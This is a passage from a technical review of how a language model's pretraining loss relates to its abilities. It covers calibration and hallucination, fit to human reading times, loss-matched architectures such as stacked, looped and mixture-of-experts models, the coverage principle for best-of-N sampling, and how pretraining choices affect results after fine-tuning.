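The last correction, δ, measures poor calibration. For all the responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total frequency in the text. If the two differ, raising or lowering all those probabilities together would reduce the loss, so pretraining tends to make δ small. A model that never errs must therefore be badly calibrated if many facts are rare.

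Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure is approximate and holds only when there are many training examples. With δ = 0, the formula gives a lower bound of 18% for 100 million training examples but 8% for one million.

The theory assumes error-free training text, so it doesn't cover misconceptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the framework has no standard of truth beyond what the documents contain. A model that repeats a falsehood from its corpus isn't hallucinating under that version.

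These errors aren't a case of inverse scaling either. A model whose probabilities perfectly matched error-free text would make no errors, but learning to match it would take an impractical amount of data. The bound applies to models that have to guess because they were trained on too little data.

Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models. Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for that answer, so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right raises the expected score.

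### Models that predict too well to resemble people

Researchers who study reading want a model that predicts words as people do. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is less predictable, so a model's negative log probability for each word, called surprisal, should help predict reading times.

In earlier studies of weaker models, those that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse in 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read short stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. They first predicted these times from simple features such as word length, then measured how much each model's surprisal improved the fit. In every family, the larger the model,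 the lower its perplexity and the less its surprisal improved the fit.

The larger models predicted names, nouns and adjectives too well to match human readers. They had been trained on far more text than any person has read and could predict words that slowed people down. But loss alone didn't determine the fit, since OPT models generally had lower perplexity than GPT-2 models of similar size and still matched human readers better.

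Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that for most models of modern size, surprisal fit human reading times best after about two billion training tokens, and the fit then worsened. Wilcox and colleagues called the general pattern "bigger is not always better" and argued for human-scale language models.

*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) reports that the internal layers of larger models match human reading behaviour and brain measurements better than those of smaller models do. If so, the mismatch between larger models and human readers arises in the models' final predictions, which the loss measures.

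### Text, prompt or proxy

The misconceptions come mainly from the training text. The same objective would reward true statements if the text were accurate. But if a developer measures loss on uncorrected web pages, the loss will fall as the model learns the mistakes on those pages.

At least for the largest PaLM model, failures on Memo Trap, NeQA and Hindsight Neglect came mostly from the prompt. Giving the model a worked example and letting it reason before answering raised its scores on Memo Trap and NeQA by more than 40 points without changing its parameters, so its low scores didn't mean that it lacked the ability. The smaller models' failures were partly due to real limits, since the same help didn't always fix them.

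The problems with rare facts and reading times come from the loss itself. Even when the text is accurate and the prompt is clear, the loss penalises a model for answering "I don't know" when it hasn't learned a person's birthday. In the reading studies, the researchers wanted a model that predicts only as well as people do, but the loss keeps rewarding better prediction beyond that point.

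## Models with equal loss and different abilities

Comparing models by loss is based on the assumption that two base models with the same loss on the same text have the same abilities, whatever their size, design or training. Researchers test this with loss-matched models, which have the same loss but differ in one of those respects. The assumption has held up well for models of ordinary design trained on the same text. It fails when the training text differs, and it has failed for some unusual designs, mostly on tasks that need several steps of reasoning.

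### Evidence that equal loss means equal ability

In the study that found a loss threshold for MMLU and GSM8K, Du and colleagues kept the training text, tokenizer and architecture fixed and varied only model size and the amount of training. They plotted each checkpoint's score against its loss. On each of the 12 tasks, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model that reached the same loss sooner. Their 28 smaller models mostly followed shared curves too.

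The rank correlation between loss and score was between −0.95 and −1.00 on ten of the tasks, and about −0.8 on MMLU and C-Eval, where many copies scored at chance. Almost any model that improves during training would show a strong correlation, so the overlap between models of different sizes is better evidence.

Du and colleagues also read losses and scores off the published charts for Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. These points mostly followed a common trend too, except that during the first tenth of its training, the largest model scored worse than smaller models with the same loss. The researchers suspected that smoothing in the charts had caused this, but couldn't check.

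Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, varied many more things, using over 6,000 saved copies of models. They measured each copy's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, and fitted a curve between the two:

L_answers ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_answers

E_text and E_answers are the lowest losses that such models could reach on the text and on the answers, and K and κ are constants to be fitted. If a change in training leaves models on the same curve, those with equal loss on the text still have equal loss on the answers.

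Changing the training text moved the curve a lot. The tokenizer had only a slight effect, and model size, learning rate and context length had almost none. Even replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba had little effect, although Mamba has no attention and instead carries information forward in a running state of fixed size.

The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu contains web pages selected for educational value, C4 contains more general web pages, and the Pile contains many kinds of text. The losses are averages over five validation texts and five benchmarks.

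| Training text | Model | Loss on general text | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same loss on general text, but their losses on the answers differed by 0.74. Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text differed by at most 0.16. Most of the gap between the two Llama models came from MMLU, where the FineWeb-Edu model had a loss of 2.24 and the C4 model 5.33. The C4 model was slightly better on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. So at a given loss on general text, the training text affected both how well a model did overall and which questions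 it could handle.

These results are about the loss on correct answers, which is easier to predict than accuracy. One Mamba model followed the fitted curve closely on ARC-Challenge, but its accuracy never rose above chance. The benchmarks were also mostly multiple-choice tests of common sense and school knowledge, and none required a model to write out a solution.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues call this relationship "perplexity-capability correspondence" and build a method on it. If the training text is fixed and loss determines ability, a developer can choose the architecture that reaches a given loss with the least compute. Small models are enough to identify it, as long as the developer tunes them thoroughly.

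Lourie and colleagues take the correspondence between loss and accuracy from earlier work and recommend checking it each time. They compared transformers that rescale their internal signals before each block with ones that do so after, plotting accuracy against loss for several tasks, including ARC-Easy. Models of both designs followed the same trend. This is a fairly mild test, since the designs differ only in where the rescaling happens. They say the correspondence doesn't hold when the training data changes, so developers can't use the method to choose which data to train on.

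### How different errors can have the same average

Suppose predicting 5% of the tokens in a text requires remembering a fact, and predicting another 0.5% requires working something out from the passage. Two models each have an average loss of 2.0 nats on all the other tokens.

| | Share of tokens | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right token when it depends on a fact | 5% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
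| Probability of the right token when it depends on reasoning | 0.5% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Loss on the whole text | 100% | 1.917 | 1.917 |

Model B is slightly better than model A at facts and far worse at reasoning, but their losses are the same. Tokens that depend on facts are ten times as common as those that depend on reasoning, so model B's small improvement on the fact tokens offsets its much worse predictions on the reasoning tokens. A developer who saw only the two losses would have no reason to prefer model A.

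The models in *Zoology* had similar overall losses but very different losses on recall tokens. Loss corresponds to abilities across models only if the models acquire skills in the same proportions as their losses fall. Models of the same design trained on the same text apparently do, at least approximately. Training on different text changes the proportions because it gives practice in different skills, and a different design can change them by making some skills easier to learn than others.

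### Repeated layers and reasoning

A transformer processes each token through a series of layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps of computation it can do before producing the next token. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) cites an early sign that this limit matters. Tay and colleagues found that a deep, narrow transformer did better on tasks than a shallow, wide one with the same loss.

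Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, found a much larger effect while looking for a way to train models faster. Their method, MIDAS, starts by training a shallow network. It then inserts a copy of the network's middle layers, trains the deeper network, and repeats both steps until the network reaches full depth. The finished model has the same size and architecture as one trained in the standard way, and they trained both on the same text in the same order.

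| Parameters | Training | Loss | Questions answered from memory | Questions about a passage | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Standard | 1.926 | 15.2% | 39.1% | 27.1% |
| 2 billion | MIDAS | 1.929 | 15.7% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| 8 billion | Standard | 1.841 | 21.1% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| 8 billion | MIDAS | 1.844 | 21.8% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

The MIDAS models had very slightly worse losses than standard models of the same size but scored 8 to 11 points higher on maths word problems. The 2-billion-parameter MIDAS model beat the standard 8-billion-parameter model on these problems but scored more than 5 points lower on questions answered from memory. On the word problems, the models wrote out the calculation and a calculator did the arithmetic. Without the calculator, MIDAS still led by 7.1 points at the smaller size and 5.6 at the larger.

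Where the copied layers go also affects ability. An older method duplicates the last layers instead of the middle ones. A 2-billion-parameter model trained that way had a loss of 1.945 and scored 24.5% on the maths problems. One trained with a faster version of MIDAS had almost the same loss, 1.947, but scored 32.0%.

On the harder GSM8K, the two 2-billion-parameter models both scored 3.0% when prompted with examples, and the larger MIDAS model led by only one point. The main experiments trained models partly on filling in deleted stretches of text, but Saunshi and colleagues report that the findings also hold for ordinary next-token prediction.

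The layers of MIDAS models remain very similar to one another after training. Saunshi and colleagues therefore suspected that these models reason better because they resemble looped models, which run the same layers several times. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) tested looped models, using next-token prediction throughout. A model that runs 12 layers twice does as much computation as one with 24 separate layers, but has about half the parameters. They also trained a model with 24 separate layers, using a penalty that pushed each block of four layers to resemble the next.

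All the models in the table learned from the same 250 billion tokens. The last column covers simple artificial tasks, such as finding d when a = 1, b = 2 and d = b.

| Model | Perplexity | Questions answered from memory | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 7.40 | 11.2% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 layers used twice | 7.90 | 9.3% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
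| 4 layers used six times | 8.79 | 6.7% | 24.8% | 56.9% |
| 24 separate layers, with the penalty | 7.38 | 12.5% | 36.4% | 57.2% |

The first and last models differ in loss by only 0.003 nats, calculated from their perplexities, yet the model with the penalty scored 7 points higher on maths and almost 10 points higher on the simple reasoning tasks. The model with only four distinct layers had a loss 0.17 nats higher than the standard model's, yet it scored higher on the simple reasoning tasks, but not on the maths problems.

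Saunshi and colleagues also compared looped and ordinary models at equal loss throughout training. The two kinds scored nearly the same on questions answered from memory, but the looped models scored consistently higher on maths problems and questions about a passage.

The size of the gain from the penalty is uncertain because it comes from the best of five settings. Another setting also gave a perplexity of 7.40 but raised the maths score by only 1.7 points. A much weaker penalty lowered the score on simple reasoning tasks by 5 points. The direction of the effect is better supported, since looping helped with reasoning in several configurations and the same tendency appeared in the stacking experiments, in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

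A small experiment on addition suggests an explanation. Saunshi and colleagues trained tiny transformers to add up lists of three-digit numbers. On lists of 32 numbers, a single layer used once got no answers right, the same layer used 12 times got 99.6% right, and 12 separate layers got all of them right. Adding a list repeats one operation, so it takes many steps but few parameters. Facts have to be stored in parameters, and running the same layers again adds none. It is still unclear why training on ordinary text should lead looped models to learn procedures that transfer to maths problems.

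### Expert models, memory and reasoning

Many of the largest language models use a mixture-of-experts design, which does nearly the opposite of looping. It replaces the feed-forward network in each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Adding experts gives the model more storage with hardly any more computation per token. The model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token, while its total parameters include every expert. A model without experts, which uses all its parameters on every token, is called dense.

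*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) first shows the difference with two artificial tasks. In one, models memorised a phone book. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters remembered more than a dense model with ten times as many parameters, because how much a model could memorise depended on its total parameters. In the other, models had to find the shortest path between two points in an unfamiliar network of 50 points. Adding experts helped little, and accuracy depended mostly on the number of active parameters.

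They also prove that a one-layer model that is too narrow cannot always determine whether a two-step path connects two points, no matter how many experts it has. A somewhat wider dense model can do it.

Jelassi and colleagues then trained dense and expert models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text, and others on mathematical text. At equal perplexity, the expert models did better on tests of world knowledge and about as well as the dense models on tests of common sense and mathematics. They suggest that a model can reach a given loss either by memorising more or by reasoning better, and that its architecture influences which of the two training favours. The two-skill example illustrates this kind of trade-off.

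Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, compared expert models with one another. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of which were mathematics, and varied how many experts processed each token from 2 to 16. They define sparsity as

sparsity = 1 − (experts used per token ÷ experts available)

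A model that uses 2 of its 16 experts for each token has a sparsity of 87.5%, and one that uses 2 of 128 has a sparsity of 98.4%.

When Nakamura and colleagues added experts and kept everything else fixed, the loss fell on both training and validation text. Scores rose on HellaSwag and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. On GSM8K, performance improved at first, but beyond some number of experts it got worse while the loss kept falling. This is inverse scaling among models that share the same design and training text. Models that used more experts per token reached a lower loss before their GSM8K performance began to decline, and they did better on reasoning than models with the same training loss that used fewer experts per token.

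Nakamura and colleagues found the same reversal in programming. They trained a separate set of models mainly on Python code. Among those with many active parameters, the sparsest had a lower loss but solved fewer problems on HumanEval and MBPP, both sets of short programming tasks.

One likely reason is a shortage of training text. Each token trains only the experts that process it, so adding experts leaves less text for each one. Reasoning scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion parameters across all experts for 125 billion tokens. Nakamura and colleagues accept that with more text, sparser models might be better for reasoning too. Their result is therefore better evidence of a limit of validation loss than of a flaw in sparse models, because the loss did not show that GSM8K performance had started to worsen.

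The two studies disagree about which abilities the loss predicts. Jelassi and colleagues found that expert models knew more facts than dense models with the same perplexity and reasoned about equally well. Nakamura and colleagues found that factual knowledge followed the loss at every level of sparsity, while reasoning did not. The studies used different training texts and compared different models, which may explain the disagreement. In both studies, among models with equal loss, the sparser ones were better at remembering facts relative to how well they reasoned.

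### Differences at the lowest possible loss

The models in the two-skill example assign different probabilities to the same tokens. Liu and colleagues studied models that assign nearly the same, almost perfect probabilities but still differ in how useful they are for other tasks.

Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss for real text, so the experiments used artificial text from sources whose true probabilities can be calculated. One source was a random grammar that builds sentences as branching trees, and another was an existing language model restricted to 2,000 common tokens. Most of the models learned to predict a hidden token from the words on both sides of it, and training continued until the loss was close to the minimum.

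The main measure of what a model had learned was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations while the model was left unchanged. For text from the grammar, the probe had to identify a category in the sentence's tree, which is roughly like identifying a type of phrase.

They found three ways to make models differ in ability at almost the same loss. Training past the point where the loss stopped improving continued to raise accuracy on the other tasks. Using a larger model raised the probe's accuracy by 2.0 to 6.9 points, depending on the source of the text. Adding an adversarial objective made the representations less useful, as intended, while leaving the predictions almost as good.

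The table gives results for text from the grammar, where the lowest possible loss is 3.196 nats.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table is an imaginary model whose internal representation of a sentence is just the list of correct probabilities for each position. Liu and colleagues calculated those probabilities and trained the probe on them directly. The look-up table has the lowest possible loss but the worst accuracy on both tasks. The standard model's representations must therefore make some useful information accessible that the correct probabilities alone do not, so a good loss can't fully explain why pretrained models are so easy to adapt.

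Liu and colleagues connect the difference to flatness. A model is at a flat minimum if small changes to its parameters hardly raise its loss, and at a sharp minimum if they raise it a lot. They measure this with the trace of the Hessian, Tr(H), which is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. If someone adds a small random number with variance σ² to every parameter of a model at its minimum, the loss rises on average by about

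½ × σ² × Tr(H)

On a third task, the model with standard training had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, and the model with adversarial training had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. The same random changes would raise the second model's loss about 2.4 times as much. As models grew larger or trained for longer, the trace also fell and accuracy rose.

Ordinary training tends to find flat minima because it estimates each adjustment from a random batch of text. Even a model with perfect probabilities will have given some of the tokens in a batch a low probability, so its parameters keep moving slightly. Liu and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this movement gradually leads to flatter parameter settings with the same loss. Larger models have more settings available, including flatter ones.

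"Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream" analyses a toy language of matching brackets to show why flatness might help models transfer to new tasks. A model can predict a hidden bracket perfectly by counting opening and closing brackets with two artificial neurons, or by combining many random features that partly cancel out. The counting solution is flatter, meaning that small changes to its weights raise the loss less, and it also works on the new task of measuring how unbalanced a string of brackets is. For larger networks, the only evidence that flatness improves transfer is a correlation between the two.

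The models in these experiments were very different from the ones developers use. They had at most 730 million parameters, were trained on artificial text, and most of them predicted masked tokens instead of next tokens. Real models also never come close to the lowest possible loss on real text. Still, the study shows that, in principle, a model's predictions on its training text do not fully determine how well it will adapt.

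### When the correspondence can be trusted

Du and colleagues argue that findings like those of Liu and colleagues don't contradict their own. Du and colleagues tested models by prompting them, at losses well above the minimum, while the earlier studies mostly tested models after further training. This is a good reply to the experiments at minimum loss, because two models with exactly the same probabilities respond to a prompt in the same way. Any difference between them can appear only when someone trains them further or examines their internal representations.

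The reply doesn't apply to the later results, because the stacked and looped models had ordinary losses and showed their advantage in reasoning with prompting alone. Keeping the training text the same isn't enough either, because the stacked models and their standard counterparts learned from identical text.

I think the design of the models explains more. Du and colleagues made their models larger in the usual way, so the number of parameters and the computation per token grew together. In the Llama and Mamba models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained, every token also passes once through every layer and uses all the parameters. Looped models reuse their parameters to do more computation, while expert models add parameters without increasing the computation per token. If knowledge of facts depends mainly on the number of parameters and reasoning depends mainly on computation, we would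 expect models with these designs to differ in ability from ordinary models with the same loss. MIDAS fits this explanation less well because its finished models have ordinary architectures, although their layers resemble those of looped models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues name stacking as an exception to their finding.

The choice of tasks also made exceptions harder to see. The largest exceptions were in mathematics, programming and artificial reasoning tasks, which *LLMs on the Line* did not test. Du and colleagues tested mathematics, but only on models of one basic design.

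Loss is a much better guide to the difference between a weak model and a strong one than to the choice between two designs with similar losses. In the stacking study, the standard model with 8 billion parameters had a loss 0.155 nats lower than the standard model with 1 billion, and it scored 11 points higher on maths word problems. A chart covering that range would show a clear link between loss and maths scores, even with the stacked models included. But switching the 2-billion-parameter model to MIDAS also raised its maths score by 11 points, with no improvement in loss.

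Lourie and colleagues designed their method for that choice. Their check on the correspondence would catch some failures, but it has to use tasks on which very small models show some progress, such as ARC-Easy. Models with 4 to 134 million parameters solve hardly any multi-step maths problems, so the check could miss an architecture that is unusually good or bad at them. Saunshi and colleagues say that worse perplexity is the main reason researchers had ignored looped models for language modelling.

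## Loss before post-training and ability after it

Most people use a model only after post-training, so developers need to know what a base model will be able to do afterward. A base model's loss helps to predict this, but less reliably than it predicts the base model's own scores. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good responses that the model already produces sometimes, and the loss is an average that doesn't show how often it produces them. Models with similar losses can also differ in how much they learn and forget during further training.

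### Coverage

In best-of-N sampling, a model answers the same question N times and a checker, such as a program that runs the model's code, keeps the best answer. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of the N answers is correct. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, work out what a base model needs for best-of-N sampling to succeed. They chose this procedure partly because earlier studies found that its results indicate how well a model will do after reinforcement learning.

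Write P(y | x) for the true probability of response y to prompt x in the kind of text the model learns from, and Q(y | x) for the model's probability. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = probability that P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ≥ N

where the prompt and response come from the text. It is the share of the text's responses that the model makes at least N times too rare. Despite the name, a lower value is better.

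An invented prompt with three possible responses shows how this relates to the KL divergence:

| Response | True probability, P | Model's probability, Q | P/Q | ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | 2.30 |

The KL divergence is the mean of the last column weighted by the true probabilities, which is 0.16 nats here. The coverage profile measures the upper tail of the same column. At N = 5 it is 10%, because C is the only response whose true probability is at least five times the model's, and at N = 20 it is zero. If C is the only correct response, the model's pass@5 is about 5% and its pass@100 is 63%, which can't be inferred from the small KL divergence.

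Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is enough for best-of-N sampling to work. If Cov_M is at most one half and the model draws at least 2M × ln(1/ε) samples, its success rate is at most Cov_M + ε below that of the reference responses. For example, if 2% of the reference responses are at least 10 times too rare, 93 samples bring the model within 3 percentage points of the reference success rate. Good coverage is also necessary in the worst case, because for any model and any N, there is some task on which best-of-N sampling falls short by at least half of Cov_2N.

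A low KL divergence guarantees good coverage, because

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

for any N above e, or about 2.72. Every response that is at least N times too rare has a log ratio of at least ln N, so many such responses would push the mean up. Responses that the model makes too common have negative log ratios and pull the mean down, but only by a limited amount. The bound allows for this by dividing by ln N − 1, which equals ln(N/e), instead of ln N. With a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, at most 14% of responses are 100 or more times too rare.

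The bound also implies a sample budget. If the text itself often contains correct responses, then

N ≈ exp(KL/ε)

samples are enough to reduce the shortfall to about ε. With a KL divergence of 0.5 nats and a tolerated shortfall of 10%, that is about 150 samples.

### Long responses

The KL divergence in these formulas is for the whole response. It equals the model's avoidable loss per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so it normally grows with length. If the avoidable loss is 0.005 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats and a budget of 150 samples. At 200 tokens, the divergence is 1 nat and the budget is 22,000 samples. At 1,000 tokens, the divergence is 5 nats and the budget is about 5 × 10²¹ samples.

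Coverage can be much better than the bound suggests. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that rarely comes up heads. Suppose the true chance of heads is 1 in 1,000 and a model learns from 500 tosses. There is a 61% chance that the sample contains no heads. The best fit to the data then gives heads a probability of zero, and the KL divergence is infinite because ln(0.001/0) is infinite. But the coverage profile is only 0.1% for any N of 2 or more, because heads is the only outcome whose probability the model underestimates, and it occurs in 0.1% of tosses. If the sample contains enough heads that the model's estimate is more than half the true chance, the profile at N = 2 is zero.

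They prove that a similar result holds for next-token prediction in general, and call it the coverage principle. Training favours the model that gives the training text the highest probability. If a model gives a training response only 1/N of its true probability, the model's log probability for the data falls by ln N relative to the true distribution. A model with many such responses would fit the data worse than the true distribution, so it can't be the best fit. Responses missing from the training data can make the KL divergence enormous, but they raise the coverage profile by at most their own frequency.

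A path-finding experiment by Chen and colleagues shows the effect of length. They trained small transformers to find routes through networks with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers of points. In 5% of the networks, half of these layers contained a fork, and the rule for choosing the right branch was too hard for the model to learn. A model that guesses at each fork has a 1 in 16 chance of finding the right route through 8 layers and a 1 in 4,096 chance through 24. These hard networks therefore add 0.14 nats to the average KL divergence at 8 layers and 0.42 nats at 24, but at N = 10 they add 5% to the coverage profile in both cases. In the experiment, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the number of layers, while coverage did not depend on it.

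The general proof assumes that the model can represent the true distribution and that training finds the best fit. Real training instead adjusts the parameters in small steps. Chen and colleagues show that, in a simplified language model, ordinary training of this kind can make coverage depend on length again, and that normalising each step to limit its size removes the dependence.

### When KL improves and coverage worsens

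Another path-finding experiment shows that a model can predict better on average while becoming less likely to find a correct answer when given many attempts. Each network had four valid routes, but the training data always used one of them. In 90% of networks, that route followed one rule about odd and even numbers, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The prompt contained enough information to tell which rule applied, but the model could not work it out.

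As training continued, the KL divergence kept falling, but coverage improved at first and then got worse. A simplified version with invented probabilities shows why. In it, the model assigns probability to only two routes, A for the common rule and B for the rare one, and can't distinguish networks where A is right from those where B is right.

| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
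| Probability of route A | 50% | 90% |
| Probability of route B | 50% | 10% |
| KL divergence | 0.69 nats | 0.33 nats |
| Coverage profile at N = 5 | 0% | 10% |
| Pass@1 | 50% | 82% |
| Pass@5 | 97% | 94% |

The later model predicts the routes better and is more often right on its first attempt. But it now almost never uses the rare rule, so it solves fewer networks in five attempts. In the real experiment, KL divergence and coverage predicted pass@N about equally well when N was small, but coverage predicted it better when N was large.

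Chen and colleagues designed the task to produce this conflict, so it can't show how common the problem is. They first trained the model on an equal mixture of three kinds of network, and the conflict appeared when they fine-tuned it on the 90/10 mixture. The closest parallel in practice is a developer who continues training a broadly capable model on narrower text. Chen and colleagues also cite experiments by a different group, led by Feng Chen, in which pass@N got worse as training continued.

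The theory also assumes that the training text contains good responses. Suppose 10% of the text's responses to a kind of question are correct and Cov_N/10 is 1%. In the worst case, all the responses that the model makes too rare are correct. They then make up a tenth of the correct responses, so the shortfall is about 10% instead of 1%. If the text contains no correct responses, matching it perfectly does not guarantee that the model will produce any. The theory can also be too pessimistic about reasoning tasks, because it requires the model to cover whole responses even though many lines of reasoning may lead to the same correct answer. It is also unclear how much coverage reinforcement learning needs.

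### Models that become harder to fine-tune

Coverage concerns what a base model can already produce, but fine-tuning can also damage what the model has learned. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, a public model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. They fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions, using the learning rate that worked best for that copy.

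Before fine-tuning, more pretraining kept improving the copies' results on every task tested. After fine-tuning on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC, the school science test. Its results roughly matched those of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion. When Springer and colleagues instead fine-tuned the copies to answer questions about images, those with longer pretraining still did better on the images but lost more of their ability on text tasks.

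Copies from one training run were also saved at different learning rates, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained separate models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and reduced the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, loss increased more in models with more pretraining. Beyond some amount of pretraining, this larger increase outweighed the lower starting loss, so further pretraining raised the loss measured after adding noise.

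They explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If the nth feature has strength σ_n, each layer has width d, and the noise has variance γ², learning that feature changes the loss after noise by about

2dγ²σ_n − σ_n²

The first term is the damage from noise in a part of the network that had been inactive, and the second is the benefit of the new feature. Once the features are weaker than 2dγ², learning another one causes more damage than benefit.

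Fine-tuning had a similar effect on the small language models. At a fixed learning rate, longer pretraining led to more forgetting. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting but could also prevent the model from learning the new task. Even with the best learning rate for each model, very long pretraining eventually led to worse results on two of the six fine-tuning tasks, and to higher loss on general text after fine-tuning on four of the six.

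These results seem to conflict with the finding that continuing to train after the loss reaches its lowest value leads to flatter minima and better transfer. Springer and colleagues reply that pretraining on web text rarely reaches that point.

The effect did not appear in an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model saw about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so it may not have trained for long enough. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, so OLMo-1B's ratio is not far from practice. But the large drops in the real models come from one small model, and Springer and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

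### Choosing a base model by its loss

Developers often choose training settings by comparing the losses they produce. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the settings with the lowest loss are also the best after fine-tuning. They trained models with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and is commonly set to 0.1. They then fine-tuned the models on six sets of worked reasoning problems.

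| Model | Tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest loss | Weight decay with the best results after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Loss and performance after fine-tuning conflicted most clearly in the OLMo-2 models with the longer training. Weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706 nats, but the two models with the higher losses did noticeably better after fine-tuning. The gap of almost 0.1 nats between the first and last models is comparable to the gap between a 3- and a 13-billion-parameter model.

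The loss predicted how well these models would do before fine-tuning. On five tests of common sense and language understanding, their average scores were 61%, 60% and 56%, with lower loss going with higher scores. A developer who tested only the base models would therefore have had both the loss and the test scores as reasons to choose the model that was worst of the three after fine-tuning.

Higher weight decay also made it easier for a simple classifier to read the topic or sentiment of a text from a model's internal representations. This may explain why those models learned more from fine-tuning, but Han and colleagues point out that the evidence is only correlational. The advantage of higher weight decay is better supported, because it remained when they varied the learning rate and other settings.

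Loss did even worse in a larger comparison. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model by continuing its training on 100 billion tokens in different ways. They fine-tuned all the variants, then checked how well several measures taken before fine-tuning predicted the better model in each of the 1,225 possible pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

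| Measure taken before fine-tuning | Common sense | Questions with a retrieved document | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on deleted stretches of text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on questions with a retrieved document, after a few examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Learned combination of five measures | 75% | 73% | 75% |

The last row gives the learned predictor's results on pairs of models it had not seen. It was right about 90% of the time when the two models differed most after fine-tuning, but hardly better than chance when they were close.

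Choosing the model with lower perplexity did worse than guessing, so always choosing the one with higher perplexity would have worked better. The likely reason is that half of the variants were trained partly or entirely to fill in deleted stretches of text, and only 15 were trained purely on ordinary next-token prediction. The five trained only to fill gaps were all worse at next-token prediction than five ordinary models trained on the same data, but after fine-tuning, four of them beat all five ordinary models on common sense. The comparison is therefore good evidence against using next-token loss to choose between training objectives, but much weaker evidence about models that were all trained on next-token prediction.

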